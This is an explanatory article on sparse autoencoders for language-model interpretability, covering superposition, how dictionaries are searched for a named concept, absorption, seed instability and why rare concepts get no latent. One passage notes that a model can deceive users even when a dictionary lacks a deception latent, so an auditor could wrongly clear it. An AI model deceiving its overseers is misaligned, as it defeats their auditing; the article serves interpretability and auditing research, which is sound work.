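# Concepts with no feature in a sparse autoencoder, and what an empty search shows

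## Sparse dictionaries and what it means to find nothing in one

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns a long list of vectors, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few of them. Many entries match something people have a name for. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained such dictionaries on a one-layer language model whose neurons were hard to interpret. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The dictionary entries were far easier to interpret, and one was active on Arabic text and little else.

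Someone who wants to know whether a model represents deception, distress, or a particular chemical can search the dictionary for an entry that is active on examples of it and inactive elsewhere. Sometimes there is no such entry. How much its absence reveals about the model depends on what a dictionary is and how training produces its entries.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) is a collection of dictionaries for models whose activations have 2,048 to 5,120 numbers. Like many dictionaries, these work on the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

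The usual explanation of how such a vector represents concepts is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each concept has its own direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. The strengths can be arbitrarily complex nonlinear functions of the text, but the activation must be a sum of the directions weighted by those strengths. One reason they give for expecting this is that a layer does mostly linear arithmetic, so the next layer can pick up a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

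*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims that the word "linear" can cover: a simple classifier can read the concept off the activation, pushing the activation along some direction changes the output, and the activation as a whole is a sum of such directions. A sparse autoencoder relies on the third claim, which is the strongest. A concept could satisfy the first two and still have no entry in a dictionary.

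The linear representation hypothesis also doesn't hold everywhere. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). They list counterexamples to the strong form: days of the week on a circle, numbers in addition problems on a spiral, and token positions in a recurrent network on nested shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, but says that directions approximate some concepts well. A dictionary made of directions will therefore miss an unknown number of features.

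### Superposition

A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. Superposition is the proposal that models store the extra concepts along directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

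Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calculates it for five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, reading off feature 1 gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1. An error of that size does little harm while few features are present at once. The number of directions that can all be within a fixed tolerance of perpendicular to one another also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

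### How the autoencoder works

A researcher can run text through the model and collect activations, but has to infer from them both the directions and the strength of each direction in each activation. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning. The sparse autoencoder is an approximate method that takes relatively little compute and scales to billions of activations.

An encoder first computes one number for each latent, a latent being one entry of the dictionary:

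f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

A decoder then adds up the dictionary's vectors in those proportions:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the activation, W, b and c are numbers that training sets, and σ is a function that turns many of the results into zeros and leaves none negative (in the basic version it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). The vector dᵢ belongs to latent i, and fᵢ(x) is that latent's activity. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training minimises the average, over a large body of text, of the loss

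‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the squared error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with any activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Each dᵢ has length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activities tiny and the vectors long. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the two aims, a faithful decomposition and a sparse one, as in tension.

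This loss has no term for concepts or for how the model later uses the activation. A latent for a concept appears if it lowers the average loss.

Two variants enforce sparsity differently. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted the TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest activities for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets any activity below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their summed activity.

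A dictionary's size, or width, is the number of latents it has. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to a million. Widths in *Qwen-Scope* range from 32,000 to 128,000. Width can overstate how much of a dictionary is in use, because some latents never activate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens, and as live otherwise. In their trials without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died. With countermeasures, 7 percent died in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

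Dictionaries are usually also reported with their unexplained variance and the average number of active latents per token, often written L0. McDougall and colleagues chose L0 targets between 10 and 150. Unexplained variance is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average of ‖x − m‖², where m is the mean activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an autoencoder that does no better than always returning the mean.

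### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same three vectors and set b and c to zero, so that a latent's activity is the dot product of its vector with x, or zero where that product is negative. Four texts, each about a different concept, give these results:

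| Concept | Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (−3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (−3, −4) | (0, 0) |
| C | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 0 | (3, 4) | (0, 0) |
| D | (−4, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0 | (0, 3) | (−4, 0) |

Latent 3 is active only on concept B. Latent 1 is active on both A and C, but if texts about C are rare, it would still look like a latent for A. Concept C has no latent of its own, yet latents 1 and 2 together reconstruct it perfectly. Latent 2 captures only part of D, leaving 16 of its 25 units of squared length in the reconstruction error.

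The unexplained variance over the four texts is 16/81.5, or about 20 percent, and all of it comes from D. The average can look acceptable even when the dictionary has mostly lost one concept.

If we replace the encoder with a TopK encoder with k = 1, it keeps only latent 2 on the text about C, and (3, 0) moves into the error. We have changed only a setting of the autoencoder, so the model and its activation are the same as before.

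A fourth latent along (0.6, 0.8) could represent C with an activity of 5, where the present dictionary uses 3 + 4 = 7, so the penalty on that text would fall from 7λ to 5λ. With only three latents available, though, giving one to C means taking it from something else, and that lowers the overall loss only if C comes up often enough.

### Probes, mean differences and steering

Simpler tools work on activations without a dictionary. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a concept whenever w·x exceeds a threshold, where x is the activation. A researcher fits the weights w and the threshold to labelled examples. Levine gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table", where a probe uses the activation at the last word to predict that the subject is plural. A high score shows that the activation contains this information, but does not show whether the model uses it.

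A difference-of-means direction is the average activation over examples of a concept minus the average over examples without it. Elhage and colleagues mention the smallest case, a gender direction from the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". The direction also includes anything else that differs between the two sets, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that factors that co-occur with the concept can contaminate it.

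In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs, replacing h with h + αd, and checks whether the output shifts as expected. In Levine's sentence, a push towards the plural should make "are" more likely relative to "is". Steering gives causal evidence, which a probe cannot. Sometimes one direction passes both the probing and steering tests. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues on several open chat models, in which a single direction predicted whether the model would refuse a request, and adding or subtracting it turned refusal on or off.

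### A concept, a direction and a latent

Much of the literature uses the word "feature" for three different things. The first is a human concept, a category that people apply to texts, such as "deception" or "black disc". The second is a direction that the model uses, meaning that the model's activations vary along it and later computation depends on it. The third is a latent, a vector learned in one training run of one autoencoder with a particular width, sparsity and training text. McDougall and colleagues use "latent" only for the learned vectors, to avoid confusing them with the features that the model supposedly has.

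A model's directions may not match human concepts even when the model has all the relevant information. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for black against white discs were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99 percent at the fourth layer. The model was tracking the board relative to the player whose turn it was. Someone looking for a "black disc" direction would have found a poor match, even though the model had a nearly complete picture of the game.

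In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, so a model may also hold concepts that nobody would think to search for. They add that a direction found for a concept may be only one of several representations of it. For example, the refusal direction steers refusal well, but other structures in the model may also contribute.

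Directions in a model's activations are not guaranteed to match the latents in a sparse dictionary. According to Levine, classical theorems show that activations determine their dictionary, up to the order and scale of its vectors, but only if each activation is an exactly sparse sum and the combinations are varied enough. Activations in real models break those conditions because their features tend to occur together. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of such features or the features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar features in different models favoured the first view. On either view, a real direction may have no latent, and some latents may be artefacts of training.

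Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs that fall under it and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. These sets can overlap without matching. In their illustration, pictures of tigers activate latents 1, 2 and 4, but latent 4 also responds to cars. They also prove that, with a basic ReLU encoder, a single latent can pick out a concept exactly only if one flat boundary separates the concept's instances from everything else. If the instances sit in the middle of a ring of other examples, no single latent can isolate them, however wide the autoencoder is, although several latents together might.

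### The empty search

A dedicated latent is active on a concept's instances and mostly inactive elsewhere. The searcher states the threshold for this, such as active on at least 80 percent of the instances and at most 1 percent of other text. An empty search is one that follows a stated procedure and finds no dedicated latent for a concept in a dictionary. The procedure and the threshold are part of the result, since a looser threshold or a better set of examples can turn an empty search into a successful one.

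*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported latents for deception and power-seeking in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A missing latent calls for equal caution. A model can deceive its users even when a given dictionary has no latent for deception, and an auditor who concluded from the missing latent that the model lacked the concept would wrongly clear it. Anyone asking whether a model represents fear or distress could make the same mistake.

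Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders work best for finding concepts nobody had specified, and less well for tasks that start with a known concept. This is partly, they say, because a reconstruction holds less information than the original activation. Searching for a named concept is a task of the second kind, so disappointing results should not be surprising.

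An empty search can have any of the following causes, and more than one may apply to the same concept.

- The model does not represent the concept. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues gave some features no direction at all when it had no room for them. In language models, Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues that found linear representations for pairings common in text, such as country and capital, and none for rarer ones such as company and chief executive. Even there, a nonlinear representation remains possible.
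- The concept lies in the reconstruction error, as most of concept D does in the worked example. McDougall and colleagues take it as known that dictionaries "completely miss out on some features" which wider ones capture, and list measuring the loss as an open problem. Missing concepts are only one part of the error.
- Several latents share the concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the standard example of splitting: a small dictionary has one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, where a larger one has separate latents for its digits, its letters and so on. A related effect is absorption, which *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains with India and Asia. Since India implies Asia, training can save activity by learning one latent for India and another for Asia except India. The "Asia"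 latent then fails without warning on some of its instances, and may drop below the threshold.
- A dedicated latent exists and the search missed it. The examples may not have activated it, or its written label may describe something else.

Missing a latent that is there is usually the cheapest of these errors to rule out, so the checking starts with the search itself.

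## How to search a dictionary, and how a search can miss a latent that is there

A dictionary can have tens of thousands or even millions of latents, so nobody reads them all to find one concept. In much published work, researchers start from a latent and find words to describe it. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, treats the reverse, finding latents for a named concept, as a separate task with its own methods. These methods differ in how much work they take and in what they can miss.

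### Searching the labels

The quickest method is a text search over the latents' labels, which takes seconds and doesn't require running the model under study. A language model usually writes each label by describing what the texts that most activate the latent have in common.

Such a label describes only the latent's strongest activity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, raises this problem with the latent known for the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent clearly concerns the bridge when it is very active, but the author estimates from a graph that it is that active less than 10 percent of the times it is active at all. If a latent responds to a concept only at moderate strength, its label probably won't mention the concept.

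Other labels are wrong. *Exploring decomposability of SAE features*, another forum post, describes a latent labeled "statistical terms and variables related to research studies" that did not activate on regressions, correlations or p-values. A study by Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of how common the problem is. They showed a language model 30 tokens that activated a latent and 30 that did not, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. The model produced a rule for 79 percent of a random sample of latents, but the rule passed a test on new tokens for only 26 percent of the sample.

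Even a good label doesn't show how often a latent fails to activate on text that fits the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests this by collecting 15 texts that activate a latent, having a language model write similar ones, and counting the share of new texts that also activate it. For some latents with a clear meaning, that share was low. Failing to find a matching label is therefore weak evidence that a latent is missing, and any latent found by its label still needs to be tested.

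### Running examples through the model

A more reliable search starts from examples. The searcher runs prompts that contain the concept and looks at the most active latents. Anthropic, for example, looked at the top five at the last token of a concept's name. But latents for punctuation, grammar or individual words are often active too, and the concept's latent may rank well below them.

Matched prompts help narrow the search. If a speaker lies in one prompt and tells the truth in nearly the same words in the other, the latents for the shared grammar have similar activity on both, so the searcher ranks latents by how much their activity differs between the two prompts.

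Baker applied this idea to SDXL, an image generator, for 20 kinds of object. A segmentation model marked the part of each picture that showed the object, so the background did not affect the ranking. Each latent's score was its share of all latent activity in regions showing the object, minus its share in regions showing other objects. Baker then trained classifiers on the top k latents, for k up to 64, and looked for the smallest k that reached 95 percent of the accuracy of a classifier using every latent. Because this target is relative, a few latents can reach it even if the dictionary has lost most of the concept to the reconstruction error, since the classifier using every latent will then do badly too.

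The ranking depends on how well the control prompts match the concept prompts. If the lying speakers also sound angrier, latents for anger will rank near the top. If the control prompts also involve the concept, as a sentence about honesty may involve lying, the difference in activity shrinks and the right latent ranks lower. Averaging over tokens can also hide a latent. A latent with activity 10 on one token of a 50-token prompt and 0 on the rest averages 0.2, so it ranks below a latent with activity 0.5 on every token. Ranking by the maximum as well as the average can help find such latents.

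### Comparing latents with a direction or a classifier

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 when they have the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Someone who already has a reference direction for the concept, from a linear probe or a difference of means, can rank every latent at once by its cosine similarity to that direction.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tried this on Google's Gemma 2 2B with concepts that are easy to check, the first letters of words. They trained a probe for each letter and picked the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. For each letter, one or two latents stood out clearly. But the latents were worse classifiers than the probes in every dictionary.

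If the reference direction captures the topic of its examples as well as the concept, the nearest latent may represent the topic. The result can also depend on whether the searcher compares the direction with encoder vectors, which determine when a latent is active, or decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction.

The remaining method, sparse probing, needs only labelled examples. The searcher fits a small classifier on the one latent whose activity best separates instances of the concept from everything else, then on the best two, and so on. To choose the latents, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the whole dictionary with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then kept the k latents with the largest weights. With k = 1, this gave results similar to those from cosine similarity. A larger k can reveal a concept that several latents share.

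A larger k also makes it easier for a classifier to pick out a concept that none of the latents is about. Zhang and colleagues partly managed this with a class of images missing from the autoencoder's training. With thousands of latents to choose from, some will also fit a small set of examples by chance. In their work on language models, Zhang and colleagues therefore chose latents on 80 percent of their tokens and reported scores on the other 20 percent.

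### The threshold decides the answer

Each method produces a candidate latent, and the searcher has to decide whether it counts as dedicated to the concept. Precision is the share of tokens activating the latent that are instances of the concept. Recall is the share of instances that activate it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low if either is low.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 tokens are instances of the concept. The searcher can treat the best candidate as active whenever its activity is above zero, or set a higher cut-off:

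| Activity cut-off | Active on instances (of 100) | Active on other tokens (of 9,900) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 198 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 82 | 41 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 70 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The example rule from before requires a latent to be active on at least 80 percent of instances and at most 1 percent of other text. Under this rule, the search is a hit with a cut-off of 2. It is empty with a cut-off of 0, because the latent is active on 2 percent of other text, and with a cut-off of 5, because recall is only 70 percent. If the rule instead requires an F1 of at least 0.75, only the cut-off of 5 gives a hit.

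Precision also depends on how common the concept is. With the cut-off at 2, the latent is active on about 0.4 percent of other tokens. If the concept occurred once in 10,000 tokens instead of once in 100, a million tokens would contain 100 instances. The latent would be active on 82 of them and on about 4,100 other tokens, so its precision would be 2 percent. On a test set with equal numbers of instances and other tokens, its precision would be above 99 percent.

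The result of a search also depends on the dictionary's sparsity. Chanin and colleagues compared the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for Gemma 2. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries where few latents were active per token, and the reverse where many were active. A rule that requires high recall will therefore tend to produce more empty searches in sparser dictionaries.

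### First letters in 36 dictionaries

Zhang and colleagues searched 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B for latents that represent each of the 26 possible first letters of a token. The dictionaries covered two types of encoder, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000) and six levels of sparsity. They tested on the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters. A linear probe on the activations predicted the first letter with 95.8 percent accuracy, so the activations contained that information.

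For each dictionary and letter, one study took the most specific latent among those active on at least 70 percent of tokens beginning with that letter. The latent counted as a match if at least 70 percent of the tokens that activated it began with the letter. This gave a match for 5 percent of the 936 dictionary-letter pairs. Choosing the latent with the highest F1 score instead also gave 5 percent.

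Many of the failures were near misses. In 55 percent of pairs, the latent covered almost all of the letter's tokens (median recall 0.97) and did not cover any other letter, but it was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. The latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues conclude that these latents stand for something like "the letter near the start", which few people would think to search for.

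A lenient searcher could count most of these as hits. In 570 of the 936 pairs, the latent covered no other letter, but only 50 of those latents had a precision of at least 0.7. The choice of test tokens mattered just as much. A written rule for "b" scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues set the 70 percent cut-offs by hand and only partly checked how much the results depend on them. They also used isolated tokens, so the figures apply to spelling and might be better or worse for a concept like deception. Their more general point doesn't depend on the cut-offs. When no single latent covers a concept, the autoencoder may still have information about it, spread over several latents that each cover part of it.

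### Wrong layers and divided concepts

Each dictionary covers one place in the model, and a concept may matter only at some layers and tokens. Chanin and colleagues gave the model a word and had it produce the word's first letter a few tokens later. By layer 17, attention, which moves information between tokens, had carried the letter to the end of the prompt. Intervening on the word's own token after that layer had little effect. Someone who searched only that token in the later layers could miss where the model was using the letter.

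Baker's method offers no way to choose a layer, so it runs at each one separately. Searching each layer is probably the right default for a dictionary search too, at least where dictionaries exist for several layers. Deception is even harder to search for, because it can belong to a whole conversation and there is no obvious token at which to look for it.

Even at the right layer and token, a search can find no latent that passes the threshold because several narrower latents each cover part of the concept. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens beginning with a capital "L". Adding a second latent to the classifier for "L" improved it markedly, but doing the same for "N" made little difference. They counted a concept as split whenever adding a latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than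 0.03. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for dictionaries, uses the same procedure.

If four latents each cover a different quarter of a concept with perfect precision, each has a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. A search would reject all four at most thresholds, although together they identify the concept perfectly.

### Absorption

Absorption, the effect that keeps an "Asia" latent silent on India, is harder to notice, because the general latent exists and looks right.

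Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words beginning with "S" that had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on the word "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe for "S" was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it supplied a similar amount of the "S" direction. Switching it off affected the model's preference for the right letter much more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the "S" component from its vector, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. A search by cosine similarity would have ranked this latent far below the main one.

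The sparsity penalty favors using one latent for two features that occur together. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Two separate latents have a total activity of 2 and a penalty of 2λ. A single latent halfway between the directions reconstructs the same activation with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. A TopK encoder has no such penalty, but combining the two features frees one of its k active latents for something else. In a toy experiment with four features, Chanin and colleagues found that the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate if the specific feature was present.

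They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Zhang and colleagues measured average absorption rates of 22 to 32 percent in TopK dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 20 to 40 active per token. With 160 or more latents active per token, the rate in TopK dictionaries was at most 2.4 percent.

In a 4,000-latent dictionary from the same study, for example, the latent for "s" had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77, so it passes the 70 percent cut-offs but fails a rule that requires a latent to catch 80 percent of instances. It missed 682 test tokens beginning with "s", and one other latent was active on 306 of them. That latent responded to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "stasis" and "isStatic", and only 56 percent of its tokens began with "s". Counting both latents together would raise recall to about 0.87 but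 probably lower precision.

The "st" latent is not simply a narrower version of the "s" latent, and Zhang and colleagues found this to be typical. Of 7,067 latents that absorbed part of a letter, none had most of its tokens inside the general latent's set, and about half of their tokens did not begin with the letter. They therefore describe absorption as an overlap between two concepts, whereas Chanin and colleagues describe a specific concept absorbing a general one. Searching only the obvious subtypes of a concept is therefore not enough.

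A better check is to list the instances that the best latent misses and see what else is active on them. In a TopK dictionary, the encoder's scores before the cut are also informative. With k = 20, the general latent still had a positive score on 85 to 96 percent of the tokens where only a specific latent was active, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, absorption accounted for only 19 percent of the tokens that the letter latents missed. In the sparsest ReLU dictionaries, the best latents covered as little as 9 percent of a letter's tokens, and no other latent covered the rest. Those dictionaries had no latent for the letter, even though a probe could read it from the activations.

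### One dictionary is one sample

A thorough search of one dictionary can fail to find a latent that another training run of the same autoencoder would have produced. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of two runs to maximize their average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

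Only about 30 percent of latents were shared between runs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary, and 42 percent for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the others.

Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent assigned as its match in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A search for a latent for these country names would find one in the first run but might well find none in the second.

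Later studies show that the overlap varies widely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Many latents recurred nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. These unstable latents were active less often, more often related to word fragments and punctuation, and contributed little to the reconstruction. As a group, they spanned much the same region of activation space in each run, so a latent may be missing because the autoencoder divided that region differently.

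Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three runs at each of three settings on Pythia 70M. With 64 active latents per token, 64 percent of latents had a match in both other runs. The figure was 56 percent with 128 active and 3 percent with 256, though most latents in the dictionaries with 256 active were rarely or never active. The researchers could predict fairly well from a single run which of its latents would recur, but this does not help with a latent that the run never learned.

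An empty search of one dictionary reflects only one training run, and the most direct check is to repeat the search in a dictionary trained with a different seed. If a concept had a 30 percent chance of getting a latent in each independent run, searches of three dictionaries would still all come up empty 34 percent of the time (0.7³). Nobody knows the actual chance for a particular concept, and an average over latents is a poor guide to it when many latents recur in almost every run and others in almost none.

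Different dictionaries are not always independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. A larger dictionary may also lack latents found in a smaller one. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* includes a tally of 22 safety-related latents from the one-million-latent dictionary, only 7 of which had a listed counterpart in the 34-million-latent one. A commenter replied that the published list was probably incomplete, so more than 7 may well have counterparts.

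### What to record

Anyone who later has to judge an empty search needs enough detail to repeat it and to see how close it came. At a minimum, the searcher should record:

- the model, the layer, and the tokens at which the search looked
- the dictionary's name, width, number of live latents, encoder type and L0, and its seed if the developer published it
- the number and origin of the examples, what the negative examples were, and how common the concept was in the test set compared with ordinary text
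- every method tried, and how far down each ranking the searcher looked
- the threshold for a dedicated latent, including the activity cut-off, and whether the searcher chose it before seeing the results
- the precision and recall of the best latent, even though it failed, and the F1 of the best two, three and more together
- which latents were active on the instances that the best one missed
- the result of the same procedure on a similar concept that does have a dedicated latent, since a procedure that misses that one too is probably at fault

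## Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

If a careful search still finds no dedicated latent, the next step is to check how often the concept occurs in the dictionary's training text. Training favors latents that lower the average loss, and a latent for a concept that appears once in a million tokens barely lowers that average, even if the model represents the concept clearly.

### What a latent saves

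In the simplest case, the value of a latent has an exact formula. Suppose a concept is present on a share p of tokens, always with strength a, and its direction is perpendicular to everything else in the activation. Without a latent, each of those tokens keeps a squared error of a². A latent with activity f reduces the error to (a − f)² but adds λf to the sparsity penalty. The sum (a − f)² + λf is smallest when f = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. The latent therefore saves a² − λa + λ²/4, or (a − λ/2)², on each token that has the concept. Averaged over all tokens, this gives

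saving = p(a − λ/2)²

If a is at most λ/2, the latent's best activity is zero, so the latent doesn't reduce the loss. A concept that faint gets no latent, no matter how common it is.

With λ = 1, five candidates for a latent compare as follows:

| Candidate | Share of tokens | Strength a | Saving per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common concept | 1 in 20 | 3 | 312,500 |
| Strong, uncommon concept | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9,025 |
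| Refinement of the common concept | 1 in 200 | 1.5 | 5,000 |
| Strong, rare concept | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 90 |
| Very common but faint concept | 1 in 2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The refinement is a weak extra detail on a tenth of the common concept's instances. If the common concept were commas, the refinement might be commas inside numbers. A latent for the refinement reduces the training loss about 55 times as much as one for the strong, rare concept. With three latents available, optimal training would assign them to the first three rows and leave the rare concept in the reconstruction error. For a latent for the rare concept to reduce the loss more than one for the refinement, the concept would need a strength above 71 if it appeared once per million tokens. At its present strength of 10, it would have to appear about once in 18,000 tokens.

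The formula is different for other encoders, but the saving is still proportional to p. With JumpReLU, which adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, the saving is p(a² − λ). With TopK, the new latent has to replace one of the k active latents, and if the replaced latent had activity s, the saving is p(a² − s²).

These formulas describe the best possible dictionary, and training may not reach it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) points out that training also learns rare features slowly. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a latent's vector shrinks in proportion to how often the feature is active. The paper proves, for a simplified setting, that the ratio of the slowest to the fastest learning time in the dictionary is at least the ratio of the most common feature's frequency to the rarest's. If frequencies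 fell as one over rank across a million features, the slowest part would take at least a million times as long to learn as the fastest. Adam, the optimizer behind many standard autoencoders, narrows the gap, but under similar idealized assumptions the factor would still be at least a thousand.

### The completeness study on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of frequency on a production model. They had trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and a growing share of the latents died as the width increased:

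| Latents | Dead | Live | One over the number of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents.

To test whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then explained what each latent responds to, and a human rater decided whether any explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

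This procedure sets no threshold for precision or recall, and it can pass a latent that responds to only part of a concept. But it was the same for all three dictionaries, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single result.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. They took this as evidence that the model has many more features than the dictionary. The list shows that the model has learned the boroughs, but not that each has its own direction at the middle layer.

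The larger part of the study covered chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The researchers chose concepts that had unambiguous one-word names and varied widely in frequency. They estimated frequency by counting how often each name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. This method overcounts a few names, such as "lead".

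Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and those it mentioned rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which latents started to appear was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves showing the chance of a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries. This chance rose gradually with the logarithm of the frequency, so some concepts above that 50% frequency had no latent and some below it did.

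### Using the threshold

The largest dictionary has about 12 million live latents, so a concept needs to appear about once in 12 million tokens, or slightly less often, to have an even chance of having a feature. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 83 times rarer than that. An even chance for that concept would require roughly a billion live latents, or about 2.9 billion in total if 65 percent of latents still died.

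A larger dictionary would also need more training text. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an autoencoder has to see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of features. If it had to see each concept 1,000 times, learning one that appears once in a billion tokens would take a trillion tokens.

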